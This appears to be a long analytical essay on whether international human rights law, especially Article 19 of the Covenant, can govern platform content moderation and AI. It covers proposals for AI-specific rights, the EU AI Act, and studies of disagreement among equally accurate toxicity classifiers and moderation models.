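Of the aims for which the Covenant lets states restrict speech, national security suits companies least, because a company has no national security to protect. Benesch concludes that no company may restrict speech on this ground on its own initiative, because that would intrude on the sovereignty of a state. If a government lawfully orders a company to delete a post that reveals troop positions, the company should comply, but it should resist a government that uses national security as a pretext. Telling a pretext from a real threat is difficult, because the company has to assess the threat, and it was denied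 this ground because it should not make such assessments.

Benesch and Sander disagree about when platforms may restrict speech to protect public order. Sander, following Kaye, would allow it only when a state has issued a legal order. Benesch would let platforms act on their own to prevent severe disorder such as mass violence. She describes riots in Sri Lanka in March 2018, in which crowds burned down Muslim businesses and places of worship. A user had reported a Facebook post that called for killing all Muslims, including children, and six days later the company replied that the post broke none of its rules. On Sander's view, Facebook could still have removed the post to protect the rights of the people it threatened, so the disagreement may matter less in practice than in theory.

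A company may also lack the knowledge to apply the aims it can legitimately pursue. Douek cites a Facebook executive's account of a woman in India who reported a photograph of herself in a pool with a man, both fully clothed. Someone had sent it to her family and employer to harass her. A moderator elsewhere might see nothing wrong with the picture. Benesch proposes consulting councils of local advisers. She is more confident about public health, since epidemics and false cures cross borders. Douek is less confident, because the health authorities that platforms relied on during the COVID-19 pandemic sometimes gave unclear or mistaken advice.

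The Covenant's permitted aims for restricting speech do not include profit, and much everyday moderation fits none of them comfortably. Between April and June 2020, Facebook took down 35.7 million items for adult nudity, and platforms also delete spam and off-topic posts. Douek argues that a state would have to tolerate most of this material, but a platform that did so might become unusable.

Sander cautions against overstating the problem, because "the rights of others" is a flexible phrase. He argues that a site for dog photographs may delete pictures of cats because its owner is free to design and run a business, a freedom Sander derives from the rights to property and free expression. But the Covenant contains no right to property and does not protect corporations' speech, so he has to rely on other sources of law. Benesch warns that a broad reading of "rights and reputations" could make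 it a "giant umbrella" for almost any moderation decision. The list of aims would then exclude very little, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on necessity, the point on which the two reviewers of the Holocaust post disagreed.

Di Stefano (2024), in *The “Limits” of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, observes that human rights law once governed only relations between states and individuals but is now also relevant to businesses. That may well be right, but a company still needs to know which of the state's aims it may adopt.

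### Millions of decisions at once

The Committee expects whoever restricts speech to justify each restriction individually. According to Benesch, Facebook was restricting more than a million items a day in 2020, not counting spam. If 98% of those decisions had been correct, the company would still have made 20,000 mistakes a day. It could not hold a hearing on each item, so its engineers had to decide in advance which kinds of mistake they preferred.

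Sander describes how Facebook did this for posts that might support the armed groups ISIS and al-Qaeda. A model scored each post on how likely it was to break the rules. The software removed a post automatically when the model's confidence indicated that its decision would be more accurate than a human reviewer's. Moderators reviewed the rest, starting with the highest scores. This is a sensible way to reduce errors, but when the software removes a post automatically, nobody considers whether deleting that post is necessary.

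Suppose that users post 10,000 incitements to violence a day. With a low threshold for removal, a platform's software catches 9,000 of them and also deletes 6,000 lawful posts. With a high threshold, it catches 6,000 and deletes 1,000 lawful posts. The low threshold therefore stops 3,000 more incitements but deletes 5,000 more lawful posts, or about 1.7 for each extra incitement stopped. A reviewer who applies the three-part test to any one of the deleted lawful posts will conclude, at either threshold, that the platform should have left it up, which does not help the engineer choose between the thresholds.

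Douek argues that human rights law, like most constitutional law, was not designed to decide which errors to "err on the side of". Her example is a slur that members of the targeted group have begun to use among themselves. If the software cannot tell this use from abuse, the company must either let some abuse through or silence some of the people it is trying to protect.

The law can partly answer this objection, because judges often assess a general rule by its overall effects, and the Committee's requirement that restrictions not be overbroad concerns how much a rule covers. In the breast cancer case, the Oversight Board asked Facebook for audits and human appeals and did not demand a classifier that never erred. Douek quotes the United States Supreme Court as holding that the risk of error in "the generality of cases" determines how much process people are due. By similar reasoning, a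 platform could defend a low threshold for removing incitement during a riot and a higher one for removing nudity at any time. But this extends the test beyond the individual cases in which the Committee developed it, and the Covenant's text contains no guidance on how many lawful posts a platform may remove to stop one incitement.

Appeals correct only some errors. The Syrian Archive, which documents human rights abuses, found that YouTube had taken down more than 340,000 of the 1.7 million videos in the archive's collection. Benesch notes that only the person who posted a video could appeal its removal, which is impossible if that person is in prison or dead. Douek argues that a company that expects errors from the start will often make fewer than one that assumes it can catch and correct each one.

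### Legitimacy without constraint

Douek also asks why companies that dislike constraints so readily endorse human rights law, and suspects that doing so places little burden on them. Critics of corporate pledges use the term "bluewashing", after the blue of the UN flag, for a firm using its association with the UN to distract from a poor record. An early example is the Global Network Initiative, which companies and campaigners formed in 2008 after scandals over the conduct of Yahoo and Google in China. Its checks on members did not reveal how much user data many of them were sharing with the US government, which became public only through Edward Snowden's disclosures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and founding member, then resigned.

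Douek also cites evidence about Facebook. The company had released four assessments of its effects on human rights in developing countries, which together were shorter than its single civil rights audit for the United States. They mostly recommended ordinary precautions for entering a volatile market. Researchers who watched Facebook's staff write its rules did not see them refer to specific human rights norms, although the company said its standards drew on such norms. In the Berkman Klein Center's *International Human Rights Law Is Not Enough to Fix Content Moderation’s Legitimacy Crisis* (2020), Dvoskin likewise doubts that human rights law would make moderation rules more legitimate. Douek's examples date from before the Oversight Board's first decisions in 2021, and a critic would now have to consider the Board's record. Douek did not expect the Board to remove the problem, because Facebook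 had created the Board.

Companies might also change the law they claim to follow. The Human Rights Committee decides a few dozen complaints per session, while a large platform makes millions of decisions a day. If platforms began publishing their reasoning as case law under Article 19, as Kaye proposed, their interpretations could influence how others read the article.

The language of rights sometimes gives a company grounds for resisting a government. In August 2020 Thailand ordered Facebook to block a group of a million members that criticised the king. Facebook invoked human rights law when it announced that it would challenge the order. Douek counts this among the strongest arguments for using that law. The example is mixed, though, because Facebook still blocked the group.

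Griffin thinks rights would be inadequate even if companies took them seriously, because many of the harms fall on groups. Documents leaked in November 2021 showed that about 90% of the "hateful" posts removed by Facebook's software had criticised white people or men. Someone whose post was removed could appeal and perhaps win, but a woman who encountered abuse that the software had missed had no removal to appeal against, and no single case would have revealed the pattern. Experience with US copyright takedowns also suggests that users rarely appeal. Other harms involve no identifiable decision. Platforms sort audiences by gender because advertisers want them to, and the most heavily promoted posts show women wearing make-up and men playing video games. Griffin considers such stereotyping an injustice, but it would be hard to name the person whose right the platform had violated. She adds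 that a focus on appeals makes a company's control of public debate look acceptable as long as it makes minor reforms.

The Covenant is less individualistic than this implies. Its rule against indirect discrimination compares groups, so a lawyer could use the 90% figure as evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess systemic risks to fundamental rights, even if no one has complained. Griffin answers that rights used as general principles are too indeterminate to constrain companies much, so this part of her case depends on how indeterminate the principles are. Her point about stereotypes is harder to answer, because the Committee can normally hear a complaint only if a victim is identifiable. She wants researchers to draw more on theories of data justice, media justice and democratic legitimacy, which start from the distribution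 of power and resources. Even so, she would keep using rights in litigation and advocacy, and she takes seriously the argument that they are necessary while no alternative has comparable support.

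## The case for new rights and rules written for AI

Critics such as Douek expect little of the Covenant in hard cases because it is vague. Other lawyers see the vagueness as a drafting problem that states can fix. They would keep the Covenant as the foundation and use a declaration, treaty or statute to add rights and rules written for AI.

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of a model's score. The bank cannot tell her why, because even the developers do not know how the model weighed her data. The Covenant protects her against discrimination, but without an explanation she can hardly find out whether she has suffered any. No article gives her a right to an explanation or to human review of her application. Courts might disagree about whether to derive these rights from the guarantees of equality and an effective remedy.

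### Shany's bill of rights

Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, proposes an "international AI bill of human rights" to fill such gaps. Although he is a former chair of the Human Rights Committee, itself an expert body, he warns against relying too heavily on courts and expert bodies to update old treaties by interpretation. The drafters had other purposes in mind, and he worries that stretching existing rights will overload them. A government that dislikes an ambitious general comment can also reply that it never agreed to it.

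Shany also thinks existing texts on AI have the wrong level of detail. Most state general principles, and the rest are technical regulations that seldom use the language of human rights. A principle that AI should be fair does not help the woman at the bank, and neither does a rule about the format of the developer's technical file. He wants norms in between, such as one that might let anyone refused credit by software demand the main reasons and have an employee reconsider the refusal.

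Shany thinks some features of AI are so new that existing rights do not cover them, though he grants that much of what software does to people is familiar. A platform restricts speech whether a moderator or a classifier deletes the post, for example, and the difference is often one of scope, speed and scale. The new features include the "black box", meaning that nobody can see how a system reached its result, and the absence of a human from the decision. AI systems may also make catastrophic mistakes that no person would, such as operating on the wrong organ. He concludes that we may sometimes need stronger reasons for giving a task to an AI system than for giving it to a person.

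AI particularly weakens the right to a remedy. When several firms have contributed to a system and it behaves in a way none of them predicted, the victim may be unable to identify anyone responsible. Shany also considers individual complaints largely ineffective here, because AI's effects are dispersed and hard to see.

His analysis covers seven areas: access to AI systems, data protection, bias and fairness, transparency and explanation, manipulation, human decision and interaction, and accountability. He proposes seven principles for the bill. Shany points out that people can have good reasons to insist on access to AI as well as protection from it. If software detects a disease more reliably than doctors do, a patient might claim its use under the right to the highest attainable standard of health, which is in a different treaty from the Covenant.

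A right to the most accurate decision could conflict with a right to a human decision. Suppose a hospital's software reads scans better than its radiologists, and letting them overrule it makes the results worse. A patient who wants the most accurate diagnosis and a patient who wants a person to decide would each have a right to cite. The hospital could perhaps satisfy both by letting each patient choose. A court setting bail could not, because the defendant and the public may want different things from the same decision. A bill that listed both rights without ranking them would leave the judge to choose between them, much as the Covenant does.

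Shany recommends starting with soft law, meaning texts that states and other bodies adopt but that are not legally binding. Human rights have been adapted to new problems before. The General Assembly recognised a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment in 2022, and an earlier treaty spelled out what general rights mean for people with disabilities. Shany observes that some major companies have only very general human rights policies, which do not explain which norms apply to which products, and that these companies tend not to offer independent complaints mechanisms. A detailed soft-law text would make it easier to check such a policy and to complain about it, but it would still depend on the companies' cooperation or on a state writing the same norms into its law.

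### Where the law is uncertain

A lawyer could accept Shany's diagnosis and still doubt that another document is needed, since so many already exist. Lane (2022), in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, examined 99 of them to see whether they made it clearer how human rights law applies to AI. All were adopted before June 2022, and they ranged from legislation and international guidelines to national strategies and company codes.

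Lane is concerned with legal certainty, meaning that people can find out what the rules are and what follows from breaking them. Victims need to know when they have a claim and where to take it. A ministry that uses software built by a private firm needs to know where its own duties end, and the firm needs to know which standards to follow and how its responsibilities relate to the ministry's. Lane also sees uncertainty about the rules as an obstacle to a remedy, because nobody can hold a firm to account without knowing what it is responsible for.

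No human rights treaty mentioned AI when she wrote, and no international court had decided a case about it. National courts had decided a few, including a Dutch case about software for detecting welfare fraud and an English one about police facial recognition, but these were limited in scope. UN expert bodies had offered some guidance. In 2020 the committee that monitors economic and social rights told states to require private actors to carry out human rights due diligence. A year later the committee on children's rights published a general comment on the digital environment that mentioned AI once.

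Lane concludes that many of the 99 initiatives add certainty and partly make up for the shortcomings of the treaties. An ethics code that never mentions human rights may still contain a principle that matches one, although how it helps protect that right is not always obvious. She finds that the responsibilities of businesses and rights other than privacy and data protection most need further clarification. Those other rights include free expression, equality and fair process, so the documents had done least for the three rights that advocates of the Covenant want to use. Her survey predates the European Union's AI Act and nearly everything else that states have since adopted, so it cannot show how large the gap is now.

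*The Inadequacy of the Current International Human Rights Regime for Algorithm Discrimination*, a Michigan Journal of International Law blog post, goes further than Lane on discrimination. It argues that the treaties are too broad and vague to deal with software that learns from data shaped by past discrimination. It also argues that because it is almost impossible to see how such software reaches its decisions, regulators can control only the input data, which may look neutral.

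That overstates the problem. An auditor who cannot inspect the model can still compare its results for men and women, and a regulator can ban a particular use or require a human check. The post itself explains that the UN convention against racial discrimination covers a practice's effect as well as its purpose, so a practice can be found discriminatory without an explanation of how the software works. The treaties have narrower gaps than the post suggests. They don't specify how large a difference between groups must be to count as discrimination, or who has to collect the data that would reveal it.

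The post also calls leading states' commitment to the treaties "hollow", citing China's failure to ratify the Covenant and American reservations to the racial discrimination convention. It adds that governments competing for leadership in AI have little incentive to agree on shared rules. If so, that is at least as strong an objection to a new treaty as to the existing ones.

### What the Human Rights Council agreed

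Governments have at least begun to address AI's effects on human rights specifically. On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote, with thirteen states from four UN regions as co-sponsors. Shany describes it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* as the first detailed resolution devoted only to the effects of AI on human rights. The Council's earlier resolutions, in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025, covered new digital technologies in general.

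The resolution has a long preamble and 23 operative paragraphs, in which the Council decides or asks for something. The operative paragraphs first reaffirm that AI can help or harm human rights and that international law applies to AI from design to use. The Council then calls on states to consider human rights when they develop their own regulation, and to take "appropriate measures" against negative effects. States should also take account of different national contexts and capacities and ensure access to information about AI systems. For companies, the preamble presents human rights due diligence and impact assessments as ways to find and address harm. It also lists the Covenant and the UN Guiding Principles among existing standards, and names transparency, explainability, "meaningful human oversight" and effective remedies as things to promote.

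Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. Someone who wants norms of intermediate detail would understandably be disappointed. If the woman refused a loan quoted the phrase about explainability to her bank, the bank could reply that the Council had addressed states, in a preamble, and did not define the word. In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society organisations welcomed the attention to economic and social rights and to the environment, but wanted stronger language on how AI increases the risks to historically marginalised groups, and more on surveillance and on freedom of assembly and association.

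Some of the new resolution's wording is also old. The Council's 2023 resolution had already called for the "adequate explainability" of AI-supported decisions, according to eNCA's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency*, and three years later the Council is still promoting explainability. It has made some progress by devoting a whole resolution to AI, which it had previously treated as one technology among several, but on explainability the new text gives lawyers little more to use than the old one did.

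### A British committee asks for a statute

National legislators can be more specific because they can create a regulator and give it powers. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of British MPs and peers, examines whether existing law protects human rights from AI. The committee received more than 70 written submissions, held ten hearings and concluded that the law is "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no single body coordinates them, and the gaps between them leave some victims without redress.

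The Joint Committee concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. On equality, it heard evidence of software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It considered the risks of AI particularly acute for groups already at a disadvantage. It also heard evidence of software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. On remedies, it said, as Kaye had in 2018, that people often do not know when software has affected them.

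The Joint Committee's most useful finding is about liability, which it believes large developers are too free to pass on to the organisations that deploy their systems. A small housing association, for example, might buy software to rank applicants under a contract that makes the association liable for any claim. The association cannot inspect or retrain the model. The developer can do both, but has little financial reason to look for discrimination. McGregor, Murray and Ng would divide responsibility according to who was at fault, but a contract may shift the cost to a party that was not. The Joint Committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. The Covenant does not set out how a developer and its customer should share the cost, so a specific rule would add something that general rights lack.

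The Joint Committee called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, strong sanctions, a ban on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for other uses. The government, which has so far emphasised economic growth, had two months to respond, until mid-November 2026, and is not obliged to accept the recommendations.

### Two European instruments

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has adopted a treaty on AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and states outside Europe can also join. Governments that join must apply its principles, including equality, transparency and accountability, to their own use of AI and to its use by private actors working on their behalf. They must also make remedies available and ensure that people affected by a system can get enough information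 to contest a decision.

A government that joins the treaty must address the risks created by other private companies' AI, but it can choose how. It declares whether it will apply the treaty's obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". A government could therefore join and leave a bank's credit model to whatever measures it considers appropriate. This compromise made it easier for states with different approaches to sign, but it left the obligations of these companies less certain, and this is where Lane found certainty most lacking. The treaty needs five ratifications to come into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and it was still not in force at the end of 2025.

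The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, so it binds companies directly. Its strictest rules for permitted AI apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits, policing and the courts. Before using most such systems, public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. So must organisations that use AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify a public authority of the results. An ordinary private employer that filters job applications with AI does not have to carry out this assessment.

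The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that relied on the output of one of these high-risk systems. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person must think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The rejected borrower could now demand an explanation from her bank without first having to show discrimination. Someone whose post a platform deleted would generally have to rely on the Digital Services Act instead, because ordinary content moderation is not on the high-risk list.

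The Act as passed set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both provisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the obligations for high-risk uses of this kind, including the impact assessment, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the starting date for the right to explanation, but that right covers only high-risk systems, and the Commission also proposed postponing the rules that define those systems.

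### Dilution, delay and repetition

Many human rights lawyers are wary of new rights. Shany reports that they fear "rights inflation", in which each new right makes the others count for less. They also see a risk in saying that the law has gaps, because a company accused of discrimination could then argue that, by the lawyers' own account, no rule covered its software at the time. Worse, a government might treat a weak new text as the full extent of its duties. Drafters can partly guard against this with a clause that preserves existing rights, as the Framework Convention does. Such a clause protects the older duties in court, but officials could still read only the newer, easier document.

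An alternative is to explain existing law. In June 2026 the UN human rights office published a report on states' existing obligations at every stage of an AI system's life, which the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* summarises. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) explains the Guiding Principles in a similar way. Such guidance can appear quickly and does not imply a gap in the law. But it cannot create a regulator or give the rejected borrower a claim that a court must hear.

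Delay is a serious objection to treaties in particular. The Covenant came into force almost ten years after its adoption, and AI systems change within months. Agreement among governments is also fragile. The Manila Bulletin's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* reports that China and India dissociated themselves from the Human Rights Council's 2023 resolution, though neither asked for a vote. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and on independent verification of its safety, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Yet on 25 November a General Assembly committee approved a draft on the UN's role in AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European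 Union had objected to it. Shany's preference for soft law makes sense here because soft law needs no ratification. But a text that is easier to adopt is also more likely to leave out whatever governments disagreed about.

Repetition seems the most damaging of the three objections, because it applies even to texts adopted on time. "Meaningful human oversight" and "appropriate measures" need as much interpretation as "necessary" does in Article 19. The AI Act is much more exact about who must do what, but judges will still have to decide when an explanation is "clear and meaningful".

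### How to tell whether a specific rule decides anything

Researchers could test this by extending the experiment that the critics' argument calls for, which tests whether reviewers agree. They would collect disputed automated decisions before anyone drafted the new rule, so that the drafters could not fit it to the cases. One group of lawyers would judge the decisions under the Covenant and its general comments, and a comparable group would also have the new rule. If the first group split and the second mostly agreed, the rule would have settled questions that the existing standards left open. Agreement alone is not enough, because reviewers would also agree perfectly under a rule that rejected every complaint. The researchers would also have to check whether the rule led reviewers to catch more of the decisions that later evidence showed to be wrong. They should also record what the second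 group still argued about, in case the rule had only replaced disputes over the meaning of "necessary" with disputes over the meaning of "meaningful".

A specific rule can settle a case that a general standard leaves open. For example, a benefits officer might approve 200 refusals recommended by software in a morning without opening the files, even though she has the power to change any of them. If the law requires meaningful human oversight, lawyers for the agency and the claimants can dispute whether her power to intervene is enough. If the law instead requires an official to read the claimant's own statement before refusing, the agency has plainly broken it. The second rule may still be a bad one, since it takes time to follow and she could read the statements without thinking about them.

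The English facial recognition case that Lane mentions, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2020, provides some support for specific duties. The judges had no firm proof that the police software was biased by race or sex, so a claim that depended on showing actual discrimination would have been difficult. They still found against South Wales Police on equality, because British public bodies have a statutory duty to consider how their work affects equality, and the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. A duty to check can therefore decide a dispute in which nobody can yet prove discrimination. The case is weaker support for rules written for AI, because Parliament imposed this duty on public bodies in general, in a 2010 act that was not about AI.

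## Whether an arbitrary automated decision breaches freedom of expression

Gomez and colleagues found that their toxicity classifiers often gave conflicting results for the same text, and concluded that deploying such classifiers would violate freedom of expression. If they are right, a laboratory measurement can show that a moderation system fails to meet Article 19, which would give supporters of the Covenant a strong example of its usefulness. The measurement is sound for the classifiers they tested, but it does not support their legal conclusion as stated, although it probably supports a narrower one.

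### Equally accurate models, conflicting answers

Some choices in training a classifier have nothing to do with its task. One is the random seed, a number that fixes the random steps in training, such as the order in which the program processes its examples. Two engineers who use the same data and design but different seeds will usually get classifiers with about the same accuracy, but the classifiers may make different mistakes. If each classifier gets 85 of 100 posts right and their mistakes do not overlap, they will disagree about 30 posts.

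Researchers call this predictive multiplicity and call the set of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), the statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film, which presents four conflicting accounts of a murder.

Gomez and colleagues counted models as equally good if their error rates on the training data were at most (1 + ε) times that of a chosen reference model. In their main experiment, ε was 0.016. The reference model got 4% of its training examples wrong, so another model could get at most about 4.06% wrong.

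They then measured conflict in two ways. Arbitrariness, in the measured sense, is the share of items on which at least two models disagree:

measured arbitrariness = (items on which any two models conflict) / (all items)

Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two different models, drawn at random from the set, conflict on a particular item. If k out of M models flag the item, then

pairwise disagreement = 2k(M − k) / (M(M − 1))

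and the researchers average this over all the items.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose only one of 35 models flags a post. The post counts fully towards measured arbitrariness, just as it would if the models had split 17 to 18, but its pairwise disagreement is about 6%, compared with about 51% for the 17 to 18 split.

### Forty classifiers and a random seed

In January 2024 Gomez and colleagues compared eight popular toxicity classifiers from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and took the most accurate one as their reference. They trained its underlying model 40 times on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about social groups, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 versions that performed well enough and tested them on sentences from ToxiGen and three similar collections. At least two of the 35 models conflicted on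 34.2% of the sentences, and pairs of models disagreed on 8.3% on average. They then repeated the exercise with a second family of classifiers, trained on a dataset called Jigsaw, and kept 16 of 20 versions. At least two of these conflicted on 23.9% of the sentences, and pairs disagreed on 6.9% on average.

Most conflicts were lopsided. At least one model disagreed with the others on 34.2% of sentences, but two models disagreed on only 8.3% on average. All of this pairwise disagreement comes from the contested sentences, so the average rate on those sentences was 0.083 / 0.342, or about 24%. If a share p of the models gives the minority answer, a random pair conflicts with a probability of roughly 2p(1 − p), which equals 0.24 when p is about 0.14. A contested sentence therefore typically split the models 14% to 86%, or about 5 against 30.

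However, "typically" describes an average, which would be almost the same if 60% of the contested sentences had a single dissenting model and the other 40% split almost evenly. An answer is nearly a matter of chance when the 35 models split 17 to 18, but it is hard to describe it that way when 34 of them agree. The legal argument depends on how many sentences split the models almost evenly, and the averages do not show this.

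The test sentences were also unusually hard. Two of the collections contain mostly implicit toxicity, without slurs or swearing, and people wrote a third, DynaHate, to fool classifiers. The reference model was right on only 58.1% of the DynaHate test sentences. About 44% of that collection is toxic, so labelling every sentence harmless would have been right about 56% of the time. When a model has barely learned the task, changing the seed can change many of its decisions. The second family conflicted on just 4.7% of a set of comments from its training data, even with all 20 versions included. Most posts on a platform are harmless, so the conflict rate there could well be far below 34%.

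Gomez and colleagues also asked whether the classifiers were only reproducing disagreement among people. They used two datasets that record each annotator's label, and called a sentence clear if all its annotators had given it the same one. The classifiers' outputs conflicted more on the unclear sentences, even though the classifiers had no information about where annotators disagreed. But their outputs also conflicted on many of the clear sentences, which suggests that training adds further disagreement.

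This comparison somewhat overstates how much the humans agree. In one of the two collections, the number of annotators per sentence ranged from 1 to 815, and a sentence with only one annotator can't show disagreement. Three people may also agree on a sentence that would have divided 35. But where people really are unanimous, a conflict among the models is a serious finding, because some of the "equally good" models must be applying the rule wrongly.

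### The judge who tosses a coin

To argue for a violation, Gomez and colleagues apply the three-part test to these figures. In a third of the experiment's cases, whether a sentence counted as toxic depended on the seed, which has nothing to do with any rule or permitted aim. They therefore liken a platform using such a classifier to their coin-tossing judge. They add that even 34% would not be a violation if clear and explainable differences in decision-making accounted for it. They also acknowledge that their sense of arbitrariness may not match the legal one.

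Even if a ministry runs the classifier, so that the Covenant plainly applies, the comparison with the judge is flawed. The judge might free one man and jail another on identical facts, but a trained classifier of this type will not treat two identical posts differently. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a comparison of hate speech detectors on German newspaper comments, notes that a classifier of a closely related design gives the same output for the same text on the same hardware. The seed had its effect during training, before the ministry began using the system. A closer comparison would be a parliament that drew lots between two draft statutes and then applied the winner to everyone. Citizens would still be living under a rule, even though it was chosen in a strange way.

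The "provided by law" requirement also tests the rule itself, not whether another enforcer would have applied it differently. Many courts assign cases to judges by rota or by lot, and in a hard case another judge might have decided differently. A convicted speaker cannot have his conviction overturned just by showing that another judge would have done so.

Gomez and colleagues anticipate this comparison. They say that judges differ because they interpret the law differently, whereas the models differ purely by chance. But chance explains only why the ministry has this classifier and not another, not why the classifier removed one post and left the next one up. That depends on the words in the two posts, though possibly in a way that no one can put into a sentence.

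Measured arbitrariness also grows with the number of models compared, but whether a ministry has violated Article 19 can't depend on how many extra models a research group trained. Suppose each model has a 2% chance of flagging a certain harmless post, independently of the others. Two models will conflict on it 3.9% of the time (2 × 0.02 × 0.98). With 35 models, the chance that none flags the post is 0.98 to the power of 35, or 49%, so at least two will conflict about 51% of the time, even though the models are no worse and pairwise disagreement is still 3.9%.

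Something like this may have happened in the experiment. When Gomez and colleagues included all 20 versions of the second family instead of 16, measured arbitrariness on one collection rose from 26.6% to 31.6%, while pairwise disagreement rose only from 8.5% to 9.0%. (The four extra models were also slightly less accurate, so their number was not the only cause.)

But independence is an extreme assumption. Models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more models reveals few new conflicts. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that related measures levelled off early on an employment dataset. A small set of models gave nearly the same result as a far larger one, provided that the researchers varied both the data and the models' parameters. The growth problem may therefore be modest in practice, but it is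 still a good reason to mention the 35 models whenever the 34.2% is quoted.

### What survives of the argument

When equally accurate models disagree about a post, the platform's rule, training examples and accuracy tests are together not enough to determine whether it should be removed. The operator therefore can't honestly say that its rule required the removal. It can say only that the classifier it happened to deploy flagged the post, and that another classifier, which did just as well on the operator's own tests, would have left the post up.

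This matters more for necessity than for legality. The Committee expects a state to justify a restriction in specific and individual terms, and "our classifier flagged it" is a poor justification when the operator had no reason to prefer that classifier. An opaque model fails to supply individual reasons even if nobody has trained a rival to it, but comparing it with rival models helps identify the posts where the lack of a reason is most likely to have changed the result. On this narrower view, disagreement between two models does not by itself make a removal a violation, but an operator that knows of the disagreement and lets the removal stand without further review will struggle to show that it was necessary.

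Gomez and colleagues also make a good point about concealment. A user cannot tell whether her post was one of the contested ones, and neither could an auditor with full access to the deployed model, because multiplicity appears only when someone compares several models. The operator already has the data and the training program, so it can find out far more easily than anyone else. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier proposal by the researcher Charles Marx and others that developers report multiplicity routinely, as they report error rates. A duty to do so would resemble the duty to check for bias that was decisive in the English facial recognition case.

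Another of their arguments goes too far. They compare choosing among equally good models to the trolley problem, in which a bystander must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it hits one person instead of five. Each model would wrongly silence different people, and the person whose post is removed is no less wronged because the same model spared somebody else. That seems right, but it is equally true of every fallible system, including a team of conscientious human moderators, since a different team could have made different mistakes. The argument shows only that a wrongful removal matters to the person affected, which is not in dispute. If the removal was correct, for example because the post was a genuine threat, the speaker has little to complain of under Article 19, and his objection would be to the procedure.

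The argument is stronger when a state orders the removal. During Brazil's 2022 elections, the Superior Electoral Court required platforms to take down content "similar" to what it had already ordered removed. Platforms had between one and three hours to comply, depending on the stage of the election, and faced heavy fines. Gomez and colleagues point out that a platform might use a classifier to judge similarity at that speed. Two equally accurate classifiers could then give different results about which posts a binding public order covers. A speaker could plausibly argue that neither he nor the platform could tell what the law prohibited. His complaint would be about the vagueness of "similar" and the short deadline, and the classifiers' conflicting results would be evidence for it.

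### Disagreement among newer moderation systems

The 2024 classifiers were small and learned the rule only from labelled examples. Platforms can now give a large language model their written policy and ask it to decide. The newer studies find a lot of disagreement among such systems, but a person could identify the causes of much of it.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) is the largest comparison of automated moderation systems. It tested about 1.34 million artificial sentences on seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and the general language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, sometimes followed by a call to action, so the target could change while the rest of the sentence stayed the same. Average hate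 scores on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For hostile sentences about "woke people", Mistral's service averaged 0.943 and OpenAI's 0.417.

Two services can score a sentence differently and still make the same decision about it. Fasching and Lelkes infer that Mistral's service flags anything above about 0.63 and OpenAI's anything above about 0.40, so both of those averages are above the threshold for their service. OpenAI's scores varied widely, though, so many individual sentences probably fell below it. The systems disagree more clearly about friendly sentences on unpopular groups. Praise for "alt-right members" averaged 0.957 from Mistral's service and 0.000 from GPT-4o. Fasching and Lelkes suggest that some systems treat a group's name as a strong signal, while others give more weight to the sentiment of the sentence.

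That is a difference in approach, and someone could write each approach down as a rule. Gomez and colleagues measured a different kind of conflict, in which only the seed differed. A platform that uses Mistral's service instead of OpenAI's is choosing a stricter policy, perhaps without knowing it. Under the three-part test, the complaint would be that users could not learn of that policy from the platform's published rules.

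*AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026), a study of therapy transcripts, contains an even clearer case of moderation models disagreeing because they have different rules. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2% of the material as unsafe and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that includes medical advice, and giving advice is part of a therapist's work.

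Models can also flag similar shares of answers but disagree about which ones to flag. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three models that screen the answers of AI systems flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of the answers, yet their agreement on individual answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.47 to 0.66. In one example of such disagreement, from *Safety-Flag* (2026), two small language models flagged a statement that public schools should not admit disabled children, and a third did not. The statement contains no slur or swearword, and the third model raised few false alarms.

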